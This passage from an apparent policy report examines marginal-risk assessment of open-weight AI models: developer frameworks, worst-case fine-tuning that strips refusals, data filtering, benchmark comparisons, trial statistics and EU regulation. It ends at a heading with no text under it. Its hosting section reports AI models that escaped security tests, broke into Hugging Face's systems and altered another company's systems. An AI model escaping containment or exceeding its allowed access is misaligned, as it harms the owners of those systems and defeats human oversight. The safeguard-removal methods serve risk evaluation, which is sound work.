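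Anthropic can now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add relatively little to the risks other AI systems pose anyway. If it does so when risk across the industry is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The chief executive and one other officer can normally approve the report, but if the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve it.

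The same policy uses a fixed baseline for another threshold, which covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. To judge whether a model crosses it, Anthropic considers what a well-funded team could do without the model, for example with only the best models of 2023. Better models from competitors would not make a new model less likely to cross this threshold, but they could affect what Anthropic does after a model crosses it. This is similar to reporting one margin over the models of a fixed year and another over today's models.

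A comparison can also make Anthropic's policy stricter. If the company has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model capable of automating AI research, it promises to delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Meta's changes matter more for open weights because the company has started publishing them again. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported in August that Meta had released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Meta applies its framework to both open and closed releases.

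Under Meta's earlier policy, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen "without this particular model". If two companies had published equally dangerous models, neither model would have met that test. The new policy also has a high threshold, which a model reaches if it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. A model can now reach that threshold even if another model could contribute as much.

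A model at the high threshold needs safeguards that reduce its risk to a moderate level before Meta deploys it. Meta says it considers the planned form of release when designing its tests. If it does this properly, it should find publishing the weights of such a model very hard to justify, because anyone who downloads them could remove most of the safeguards.

Meta still compares its models with others, but mostly to anticipate risks and put its test results in context. The test in the table comes earlier, when Meta chooses which catastrophes to plan for. Meta includes only those that people could not cause in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost using existing tools without general-purpose AI. As with California's exception, developers therefore cannot dismiss a risk because other AI models already pose it.

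How well these promises work depends on the people who apply them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading developers' frameworks had become more complete as American and European deadlines approached, but sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who decides. A developer that publishes weights because of a mistaken comparison cannot take them back.

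### Scrutiny that depends on distance from the frontier

Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* specifically for open releases, so it addresses this difficulty directly. The amount of testing depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. If a model exceeds them, the framework also calls for an outside audit and continuous monitoring. If it is well below them, the framework relies mostly on simplified tests and self-governance by developers and the open-source community.

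The developer decides whether to publish by placing the model in one of three zones according to the risk that remains after safeguards, not by the comparison alone. In the green zone, it can publish the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions whose safeguards other people have removed. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release.

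To judge the risk, the developer considers where people might use the model, who might misuse it, what they could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. It should test the model after modifying it as a well-resourced attacker might. For this reason, Concordia AI and Z.AI think the danger threshold should be set at a lower measured capability for open-weight models than for closed ones.

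Separating the amount of testing from the decision to publish avoids the common mistake of treating "no better than what exists" as "safe". The amount of testing can still affect the decision, because a developer that tests lightly might miss that its model belongs in the red zone. The framework's focus on capabilities in "risk-relevant domains" suggests that developers should compare models separately in each domain, which would reduce this danger.

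All of this is voluntary. The developer makes the comparison, chooses the zone and faces no legal penalty for getting either wrong.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in the summer of 2026 because it was concerned that people could use the model for harm as well as good. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it through an API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

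At each stage before the last, Z.AI could still have changed its mind. It could also have compared GLM-5.3 with models released in the meantime and revised its view of how much the weights would add. None of this would have delayed its duties in the EU if customers there could already use the API, as with K3.1 Pro.

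## What evidence a marginal-risk assessment needs

In the invented example, attempts at a harmful task succeeded 34 percent of the time with a new model and 30 percent with the best open-weight model already available. A real developer would have to measure both rates by testing the models as attackers would use them, with refusals removed and perhaps with extra training and tools such as a web browser.

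In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They argue that the usual practices suit closed models and miss the particular risks of open ones, and they propose four criteria for testing in proportion to those risks. One family's evaluations met all four criteria, and most families' evaluations met none.

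### Testing a model as an attacker would use it

The most thorough public attempt at a marginal-risk assessment is probably OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*) simulated an attacker by modifying the model. They trained one version to comply with harmful requests, after which it refused almost nothing, and trained others to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning experts and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

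OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions the tests were meant to answer. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level that OpenAI's own policy calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The second, and the only one about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

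Most of the biology tests used harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. For one test, PhD scientists wrote out laboratory procedures they had used that weren't available online. They then described an experiment that had gone wrong and asked for the cause. Twelve other experts answered 52 of these questions to show how well specialists do.

The retrained gpt-oss generally scored higher than the other open-weight models tested, including DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, though often only slightly. Wallace and colleagues also compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, as a stand-in for what attackers might get by evading a closed model's safeguards. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. In four further tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored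 about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528.

Training helped much less with hacking. After practising on 264 security puzzles, the model did slightly better on the hardest ones, but the improvement was within the margin of error and the model still did worse than o3. In simulated computer networks, all the models failed every time unless the testers gave them hints. OpenAI's safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, and the company published the weights.

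Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing models, because they lacked the capacity to do it for each one. Retraining would presumably have improved those models too, so gpt-oss's true margin over them in biology was probably smaller than the measured one. Overstating the margin is a safe error for a developer deciding whether to publish gpt-oss, but not for a regulator tracking total risk, because it means understating what attackers could already do with DeepSeek or Kimi.

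The study could also have underestimated gpt-oss. The training data for hacking included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the model worked with fairly simple tools. Many of its failures had little to do with security, since it often managed its time badly or abandoned promising approaches. Better software around the model might fix some of these failures without changes to the weights.

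In the conference version, Wallace et al. (2026) conclude that the net new harm from the release is limited. They may well be right, but they measured capability, which is only one part of marginal risk.

### Whether safeguards and gaps in knowledge last

A developer can report how often its model refuses harmful requests, but those refusals matter only if they persist after someone modifies the model. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues built *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), software that removes a model's safeguards and measures its knowledge, how often it complies with harmful requests and the quality of its answers before and after. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters on biology, chemistry and hacking. The larger the model, the wider the gap in dangerous capability between the safeguarded and modified versions. Refusal rates are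 therefore most misleading for the largest models, and testing the smallest model in a family reveals little about the largest.

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes cases where a very small amount of further training, on unrelated material, restored that knowledge. It also cautions that the usual tests can overstate how durable such defences are. A claim of durability is weak evidence unless someone with skill and a budget has tried hard to break the defence.

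Keeping dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better than patching a model afterwards. The main experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered out text related to biological weapons before training. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering needed less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Concordia AI and Z.AI conclude from this and similar studies that filtered models resist harmful fine-tuning far better than patched models, with no loss on unrelated tasks. But an attacker can still give a filtered model the missing information, for instance through a search tool.

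OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed hazardous biology material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After both models had similar training to stop refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

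Halving a dataset is much milder than removing it, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Casper and colleagues suspect that details of the method matter a great deal, and complain that developers often don't report how much data they filtered. So far, filtering whole scientific fields appears to work better than filtering niche topics. For hacking, it is unclear whether filtering can work without also damaging the skills defenders need.

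The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model near the frontier, and that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, from 90.5 percent, so Moonshot can fairly say that this safeguard made the model less dangerous than it could have been. But the published model still scored 48 points above its predecessor, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of the gain. The 9.5-point drop is not evidence of low marginal risk, because attackers never had the 90.5 percent version.

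It is also unclear how much of the drop would remain if an attacker retrained the model. Since K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, the filtering may have covered only the later training, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* approach filters from the start. To find out, someone would have to retrain the model on hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measure how quickly the score recovered.

### Comparing models under the same conditions

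A margin means little if one developer tested its model with a web browser and unlimited time while another tested with no browser and a time limit. Ziosi and colleagues add that small differences in a prompt's wording can change the results, and that testers may give a model fewer attempts or weaker tools than real users would.

Even a fair comparison can produce contradictory results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking and several other models on the same two hacking benchmarks. On CVE-Bench, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 percent and gpt-oss, the best of the other open-weight models tested, scored 42.2. On Cybench, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0 and gpt-oss scored 49.5. If the threshold were a 5-point increase over gpt-oss, Kimi K2 Thinking would exceed it on CVE-Bench but score 9.5 points below gpt-oss on Cybench.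 A regulator would have to choose the benchmark in advance or treat any increase in a relevant skill as an increase in risk.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, is one of the more careful comparisons of open and closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 security tasks, ranging from ones for people with a general technical background to ones that usually require ten years' experience. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

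AISI also measured how far the models got through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated that leading open models lag behind closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

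AISI has fewer networks than tasks, so it regards the network result as weaker evidence. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI's testers did not try to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag is probably a little shorter.

Knowing how many months open models lag behind closed ones helps defenders, who can use closed models to prepare for what open ones will soon be able to do. The lag measures marginal risk less well, because a four-month lag means a much larger capability gap when those months include a breakthrough than when progress is slow. AISI saw some of its largest capability jumps ever in April 2026, with the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautions that its lag estimate does not predict when open models will match them.

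Soon afterwards, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which allowed a direct comparison between open-weight models. The trade publication TechInformed reported that in a simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model, and step 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. K3's six-step lead over GLM-5.2 can't be converted into a percentage of risk, because the later steps are harder and take longer.

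Refusals complicate comparisons with closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. Counting those refusals as failures would make Claude look like the weaker model, which would misrepresent its capability but might correctly reflect how much help an ordinary attacker could get from it. An assessment should report both capability and the help available to an ordinary attacker.

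### How much better people do

None of these tests shows how much a model helps a person, because OpenAI's experts answered questions without a model and AISI's models attacked networks on their own. To measure uplift, researchers can run a randomised trial, in which they assign people at random to groups with different tools and compare how many in each group succeed. If the trial is large enough, random assignment separates the effect of the tools from differences between the people.

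In a trial of marginal risk, the choice of comparison group matters as much as the randomisation. If one group has the new model and the other has only a search engine, the trial measures what the model adds to a pre-AI baseline. To measure what a release adds to today's open models, the trial should give the second group the best of those models, with its refusals removed as well.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to use harmless tasks that need similar skills. They should allow for the possibility that a model makes people worse at those tasks, for instance by giving confident but wrong instructions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reasonably avoids "uplift" as its main term, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

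The biggest practical obstacle is the number of people. Suppose 30 percent succeed with the existing model and 35 percent with the new one. By the usual standards, a trial should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and no more than a 5 percent chance of reporting one when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

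p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent standard, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent standard. With success rates of 0.30 and 0.35, the formula gives about 1,370 people per group, or 2,740 in all. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of people, because the difference is squared in the denominator.

| Comparison | Difference | People per group |
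|---|---|---|
| New model (34%) and no modern AI (10%) | 24 points | about 43 |
| New model (35%) and best open-weight model (30%) | 5 points | about 1,370 |
| New model (34%) and best open-weight model (30%) | 4 points | about 2,130 |

A trial with 100 people per group would already be expensive if each person spent weeks in a laboratory, yet it could reliably detect a rise from 30 percent only if the rate reached about 49 percent. If the trial found no significant difference, the new model could still have raised the rate by 10 percentage points.

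Risk creep aside, the table also shows that a fixed baseline is preferable because it makes the margin easier to measure. The margin over a world without AI is large enough for a small trial to detect, whereas the margin over last month's best model is small and becomes harder to measure as releases become more frequent and each improves less on the last.

Detecting a difference is also easier than showing which side of a threshold it falls on. If the true margin is 4 points and the limit is 5, a developer would need about 34,000 people per group to show with the same confidence that the margin is below the limit, because the study would have to detect a gap of 1 point. Even if the true margin were zero, the developer would need about 1,320 people per group.

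Automated tests are cheaper because a model can attempt the same task thousands of times, but repeated attempts do not make up for having few tasks. Only 8 of AISI's 70 tasks were at the expert level, so reliably solving one more raises a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points. Testers can reduce this noise by giving both models the same tasks and comparing the results task by task, but a developer that wants to measure the margin precisely would still need many more tasks than most benchmarks have.

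### Money, skill and defenders

Two models with the same success rate can add very different amounts of risk if one is much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long run in its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 71 times for the price of one run with Claude. If each run had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the attacker would have about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 71 runs.

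That calculation makes the cheap model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, look better than it is. It got less far into the network than the others, and repeated attempts do not help if a model always gets stuck at the same step. Many failed attempts may also alert the victim. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest puzzles to solve 75 percent of them. They thought this was feasible for someone searching public code for flaws but would likely deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

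The cost of a real task is more informative than the cost of a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A criminal group could easily afford that, but a fraudster who makes a few dollars from each victim might not.

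An assessor also has to decide how much skill and money to assume an attacker has. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing the attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would record these before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance. This would stop a developer from seeing the results and then choosing an attacker too poor or unskilled to cause harm.

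Attackers can also share work. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and notes that an ordinary user can download a version whose safeguards a professional team has already removed. Later users avoid the cost of modifying the model but still have to pay to run it, so hardware may be a real barrier for a model as large as K3.1 Pro, though a weaker one if someone sells access to the modified version.

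The assessor should also count defenders' gains, but only those beyond what their existing closed models provide. If a company's security team already uses a closed model that is better than a new open one, the open model may add little for the team but a lot for attackers whom the closed model refuses.

The Firefox test shows why speed matters. A defender benefits from finding a flaw only if users install the fix before an attacker exploits it. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term, but a poll is weak evidence for this. Better evidence would be how long organisations take to fix flaws with and without the model, and how long attackers take to exploit them.

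A developer can change this balance by giving defenders access first. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes staged releases and support for defenders as part of the company's approach. A marginal-risk estimate made before such a programme could be too high by the time the developer releases the weights, provided defenders have used the time to prepare.

### What people can observe after a release

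Once the weights are public, an assessor can check some of the predictions. Downloads are the easiest figure to find. CAISI reported that, a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same stage, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Such differences are a weak indication of how many new attackers a release might reach.

Download counts do not show how many people use a model. A company's automated systems can download the same files hundreds of times, and someone who downloads them once can run a service for thousands of people. Hugging Face's figures also leave out people who copy a model from another repository.

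Published derivatives show some of what people have done with a model. A sudden rise in versions without safeguards would be a warning sign. This evidence is incomplete, however, because many uploaders do not identify the original model or its licence terms, and the most dangerous versions are probably the least likely to be published.

Documented misuse is the most direct evidence. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This strongly supports the high marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues had assigned to sexual imagery. Investigators could establish the finding because they can examine the images in circulation. But someone who uses an open-weight language model to plan an attack may leave nothing that identifies the model, and its developer has no logs to check.

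A lack of known incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety, and it is weakest for rare catastrophes, which would probably not have happened yet even if the risk were real. Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest indirect methods, such as studying the abuse of similar closed models, whose developers have logs. Researchers can learn from those logs what people attempt, but not how many would switch to an open model once a company closed their accounts.

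This evidence comes too late for the decision it concerns, but it can improve the next assessment by showing which models attackers actually use. The most capable open-weight model is a poor baseline if almost nobody uses it because it is too expensive to run.

### Who tests the model

The developer knows its model best but has an interest in the assessment's result. OpenAI dealt with this by asking outsiders to review its plans for testing gpt-oss. One was the research non-profit METR, whose account of the review shows the value and limits of such an arrangement.

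METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting 9. One recommendation showed that a biology benchmark needed further checks, and OpenAI corrected an earlier version that had overestimated the models' performance. But OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether it should publish the weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and removed one passage from its account at OpenAI's request, but did not change its conclusions.

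METR also asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them. An outsider could therefore check how OpenAI tested the model but not what result would have stopped the release. In a legal test, the threshold would have to be public, or at least known to the regulator before testing began.

Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI can test several developers' models in the same way, which no single developer is likely to do for its competitors. So far, they have often published results for open-weight models after release. To influence the decision, they would need the weights beforehand and enough staff to test dozens of model families a year.

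The EU's principle of proportionality also limits which tests it can require. A test must be suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026), written by AI Office staff and outside researchers in a personal capacity, applies this principle to model testing. It proposes starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the cheap ones are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk.

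One example is a model that might find and exploit unknown flaws in software. In the cheapest of three benchmarks, the tester points the model to the flawed code. A model that fails this test is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, so testing can stop. Success proves little, because a real attacker would first have to find the flaw, so the tester moves on to a more realistic and more expensive benchmark.

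Running a cheap test first could spare most harmless models an expensive assessment. For open-weight models, the test would need to use a version with refusals removed, and preferably with some extra training, because a model could otherwise pass only because it refused to answer. This approach is also better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at measuring a small margin between two capable models, which would require running the expensive tests on both.

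### Who has to prove what

Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points, and a developer runs a trial with 1,370 people per group in which 34 percent succeed with the new model and 30 percent with the old one. The measured margin of 4 points is under the limit, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 7.5 points, so the true margin could be over it.

If the regulator goes by the best estimate, the model passes. If the developer has to prove that the margin is below 5, the model fails, because the interval extends to 7.5. If the regulator has to prove that the margin is above 5, the model passes easily. The data are the same in all three cases, so the outcome depends on the rule on burden of proof.

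The burden of proof also affects how well people test. If the regulator has to prove danger, a developer benefits from running a small, imprecise trial, because a wide confidence interval is unlikely to establish that the model is dangerous. Requiring the developer to prove safety gives it a reason to pay for a larger trial, but a university lab with a harmless model may be unable to afford one. The AI Act puts the burden on providers who argue that a model above the computing threshold poses no systemic risk. These providers have already spent millions on training, so they are more likely than a university lab to be able to afford a large trial.

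There are good reasons to put the burden on developers of the most capable open models. They hold the information, and they cannot correct a mistaken release. Concordia AI and Z.AI also find that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for models behind an interface, mostly because nobody knows how long the safeguards will last. Mougan and colleagues give considerable weight to continuing to test until the assessor is confident enough, an approach they connect to the EU's precautionary principle.

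The objection is that a developer may never be able to prove safety, however much it spends. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that extensive testing had not ruled out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If a well-funded company cannot rule this out for its own closed model, a strict burden of proof could in practice ban open releases near the frontier. A legislature might want such a ban, but it should decide on one openly rather than let it follow from a statistical rule.

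As a middle option, a regulator could require the developer to show that the most likely margin is under the limit and that the upper end of the interval is under a second, higher limit. The second limit could be stricter for biological weapons than for fraud, because a mistake about biological weapons would do more harm.

### How long a result stays valid

The baseline can change during testing. SecureBio's tests of gpt-oss did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis. SecureBio's list of competing models was therefore already out of date when OpenAI published gpt-oss.

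Models' hacking skills have been improving especially fast. AISI tracks how long a task, measured in human experts' time, leading models can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If 4.7 months is right, the length grows about 2.4-fold in six months, so a comparison with the leading models from six months ago is of little use.

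A model's margin over the best open-weight alternative shrinks as others publish better models. But its margin over a world without AI can grow, because people build better tools around the same weights, and those tools might correct faults like the ones that limited gpt-oss's performance at hacking.

Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release. This works well until the weights are public, because after that other people make most of the changes and the developer may never hear about them.

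A regulator could give each assessment an expiry date, perhaps three months for hacking and longer for fields that change more slowly. The developer of a closed model or a staged release would test again at expiry and add safeguards if necessary. A developer that has published the weights cannot recall the copies, though an expired assessment could still prompt a warning, help defenders prepare or change the baseline for the next model. The original assessment therefore has to include a margin for better tools, and the developer has to choose the size of that margin before those tools exist.

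## Could a marginal-risk threshold decide when hosting is regulated?

Suppose the EU amended the AI Act so that uploading a model counted as placing it on the market only if the upload added more than a set amount of risk. A company whose model fell below the threshold would have no duties under the Act, even if it published the model for commercial reasons. No legislature has tried this with open weights, so any judgement about how it would work is largely an inference from rules and tests designed for other purposes.

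The case for such a threshold rests on five premises:

1. Legal duties should fall where a release adds risk.
2. A developer can estimate the added risk before it uploads the model.
3. The uploader or the host can find out the result.
4. The result is stable enough to fix the model's legal status.
5. Developers cannot easily manipulate the result.

The law could tolerate some weakness in these premises if marginal risk only set the tier, because a developer whose model's risk was underestimated would still have some duties, though lighter ones than it should. If marginal risk were the trigger, the same error would leave the developer with no duties, and the Commission might never hear of the model.

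### Where the duties should fall

The argument for tying duties to added risk is most persuasive when a duty would block a release. *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that policymakers should find out whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only affects who can use it easily. Blocking a model would do little to control a capability that people can already get by downloading other models.

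Regulating hosting could also hurt defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Uren (2026) recounts in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with closed frontier models, but their safeguards interfered because the work involved real attack commands. The company then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days.

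Most of the AI Act's duties, however, require developers to investigate, keep records and deal with the problems they find, without blocking anything. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should excuse it from the same tests. Similar faults in other models would not excuse it either, since each model can cause accidents among its own users.

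Governments can sensibly use added risk to decide whether to stop a release to prevent misuse, but it is a poor guide to whether a developer should have any duties at all.

### What an uploader could know

Marginal risk is easy to estimate for some models. A model probably adds little risk if it needs just as much hardware as the best open model and is worse at every dangerous task, even after testers have removed its refusals and retrained it. But near the threshold, even a well-funded developer would struggle to tell a margin of 4 points from one of 6.

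A comparison on release day also leaves out what people do with the model later. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, gives the example of DeepSeek R1, whose better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get around its safeguards. Further fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards again.

Raman and colleagues favour "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. Such thresholds are reasonable for deciding how much testing a model needs. But a cautious threshold for regulating hosting would have to include every model that might add risk, and so nearly every model near the frontier.

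The developer is usually the only party with any test results. Someone who uploads a modified copy often hasn't tested it, and a host with two million repositories mostly has only the files. Under the American export rule of January 2025, companies could classify their own models using official guidance or technical opinions from two government bodies, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. That might have suited the few companies whose models were large enough to need a licence. Hobbyists and repository operators would need an answer they could look up, so a regulator would have to assess the models itself or publish other people's results.

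### How a developer could get the result it wanted

Besides splitting a large advance into small releases, a developer could avoid regulation by raising the baseline. Suppose an employee anonymously uploads an almost finished version of a model. The official version, published a week later, would add almost nothing to what people can already download, so the company would escape the law by releasing its model carelessly. A legislature could exclude a developer's own leaked or earlier models from the baseline, but the regulator would then have to prove where an anonymous upload came from.

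A developer could also just wait. If two companies had equally strong models, each would benefit from letting the other publish first.

Developers can manipulate training compute too. By training a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, a developer can get more capability from fewer operations. But a regulator can check a compute figure against hardware records and cloud bills, whereas no record exists of what attackers would have done without the release.

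### Testing a model to learn whether it needs testing

A marginal-risk trigger is circular, because a developer has to assess a model to learn whether the law requires an assessment. The assessment could also cost far more than complying with the duties it removed. An open-source developer outside the systemic-risk class already has to produce little more than a copyright policy and a training summary. Even if its model added nothing to the best open one, a trial would need about 2,640 people to show that the margin was below 5 percentage points. The developer would have little reason to run that trial to avoid writing two documents. The developer of a model with systemic risk would save much more, but it can already argue that its model should not be in that class.

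Regulators could first screen models with a measure that is easy to apply. Raman and colleagues observe that training compute has become the common first measure for identifying models that need closer oversight. The 2025 export rule shows that a compute threshold can also rise as models advance. According to the National Law Review, the rule did not control closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. The exemption therefore grew as developers published larger models.

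The rule also had a formula for models that companies derived from published weights. Such a model stayed outside the rule unless the additional training took more operations than this limit:

limit = the larger of 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 0.25 × C

C is the number of operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. If C is 6 × 10²⁵, a quarter of it is 1.5 × 10²⁵, so the fixed figure applies. Once C passes 10²⁶, the limit is a quarter of C, so a C of 4 × 10²⁶ gives a limit of 10²⁶.

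A company with good records could do this calculation in minutes, but the formula doesn't measure risk or capability. For example, the small fine-tuning run described earlier could remove a model's safeguards with about four million times fewer operations than the fixed figure.

If a compute screen determines who must do an assessment, compute triggers regulation, and marginal risk matters only for developers the law already covers. Benchmarks would come closer than compute to measuring danger, and a regulator could require developers to run a short set of them with the model's refusals removed. But that requirement would itself be a legal duty, and it would apply before anyone knew the model's marginal risk.

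### Duties that serve another purpose

A single marginal-risk trigger would also remove duties unrelated to attackers, such as the duty to have a copyright policy, which Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) confirms applies even to exempt open-source developers. If a developer trains a model on a novelist's books without permission, the novelist's complaint is no weaker because another company did the same thing first. Yet if the model added no risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons, the developer would no longer need a copyright policy, and the novelist would lose the training summary that might have revealed the use of the books.

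A legislature could avoid this by applying the threshold only to safety duties. Any commercial upload would still require a copyright policy and a training summary, but only a release above the threshold would require a risk assessment. This answers the objection completely but gives up the original idea, because the upload would trigger the law and marginal risk would only determine a model's tier.

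### A status that other people can change

If the baseline is the best open model, a developer's legal position depends on what its competitors publish. A model above the threshold on Monday could be below it by Friday if a competitor's release raised the baseline. Most changes would favour the developer in this way, but its model's margin over the baseline could also grow, for instance if new tests showed that the baseline model was less capable than previously thought.

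This is a serious weakness in a law with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that American due process requires clear definitions of violations, and the EU has a similar principle of legal certainty.

The trigger would also fit badly with the word "first" in the Act's definition of placing on the market. Suppose Kimi K3 had come out below the threshold, and so never counted as placed on the market, but further training then took K3.1 Pro above it. The Commission would probably treat the two as one model, which people had already been downloading for months, so uploading K3.1 Pro might not count as the model's first supply. The legislature would have to define a new event, such as the first supply of a version above the threshold.

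A fixed baseline would make it predictable whether hosting a model is regulated, but only by turning the threshold into a capability limit. That limit would also cover models that add no risk beyond that of today's best open model.

A regulator could instead publish reference results every three months and let developers use them for any upload in that period. Uploaders would get a definite answer, but it would sometimes be out of date. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* puts the average lag between the best closed and open models at about three months, so by the end of a quarter the best open model could be as capable as the best closed one was at the start.

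A public ranking of downloadable models by how well they write malware would be useful to criminals, so it might be better for the regulator to publish the scores without the models' names. Developers would also want a chance to challenge the results. When the European Commission plans to reject a provider's argument that its model poses no systemic risk, it has to send a draft decision, hear the provider's response and give the provider access to the file. It could hardly do that for every developer affected by a quarterly list.

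### Four possible designs

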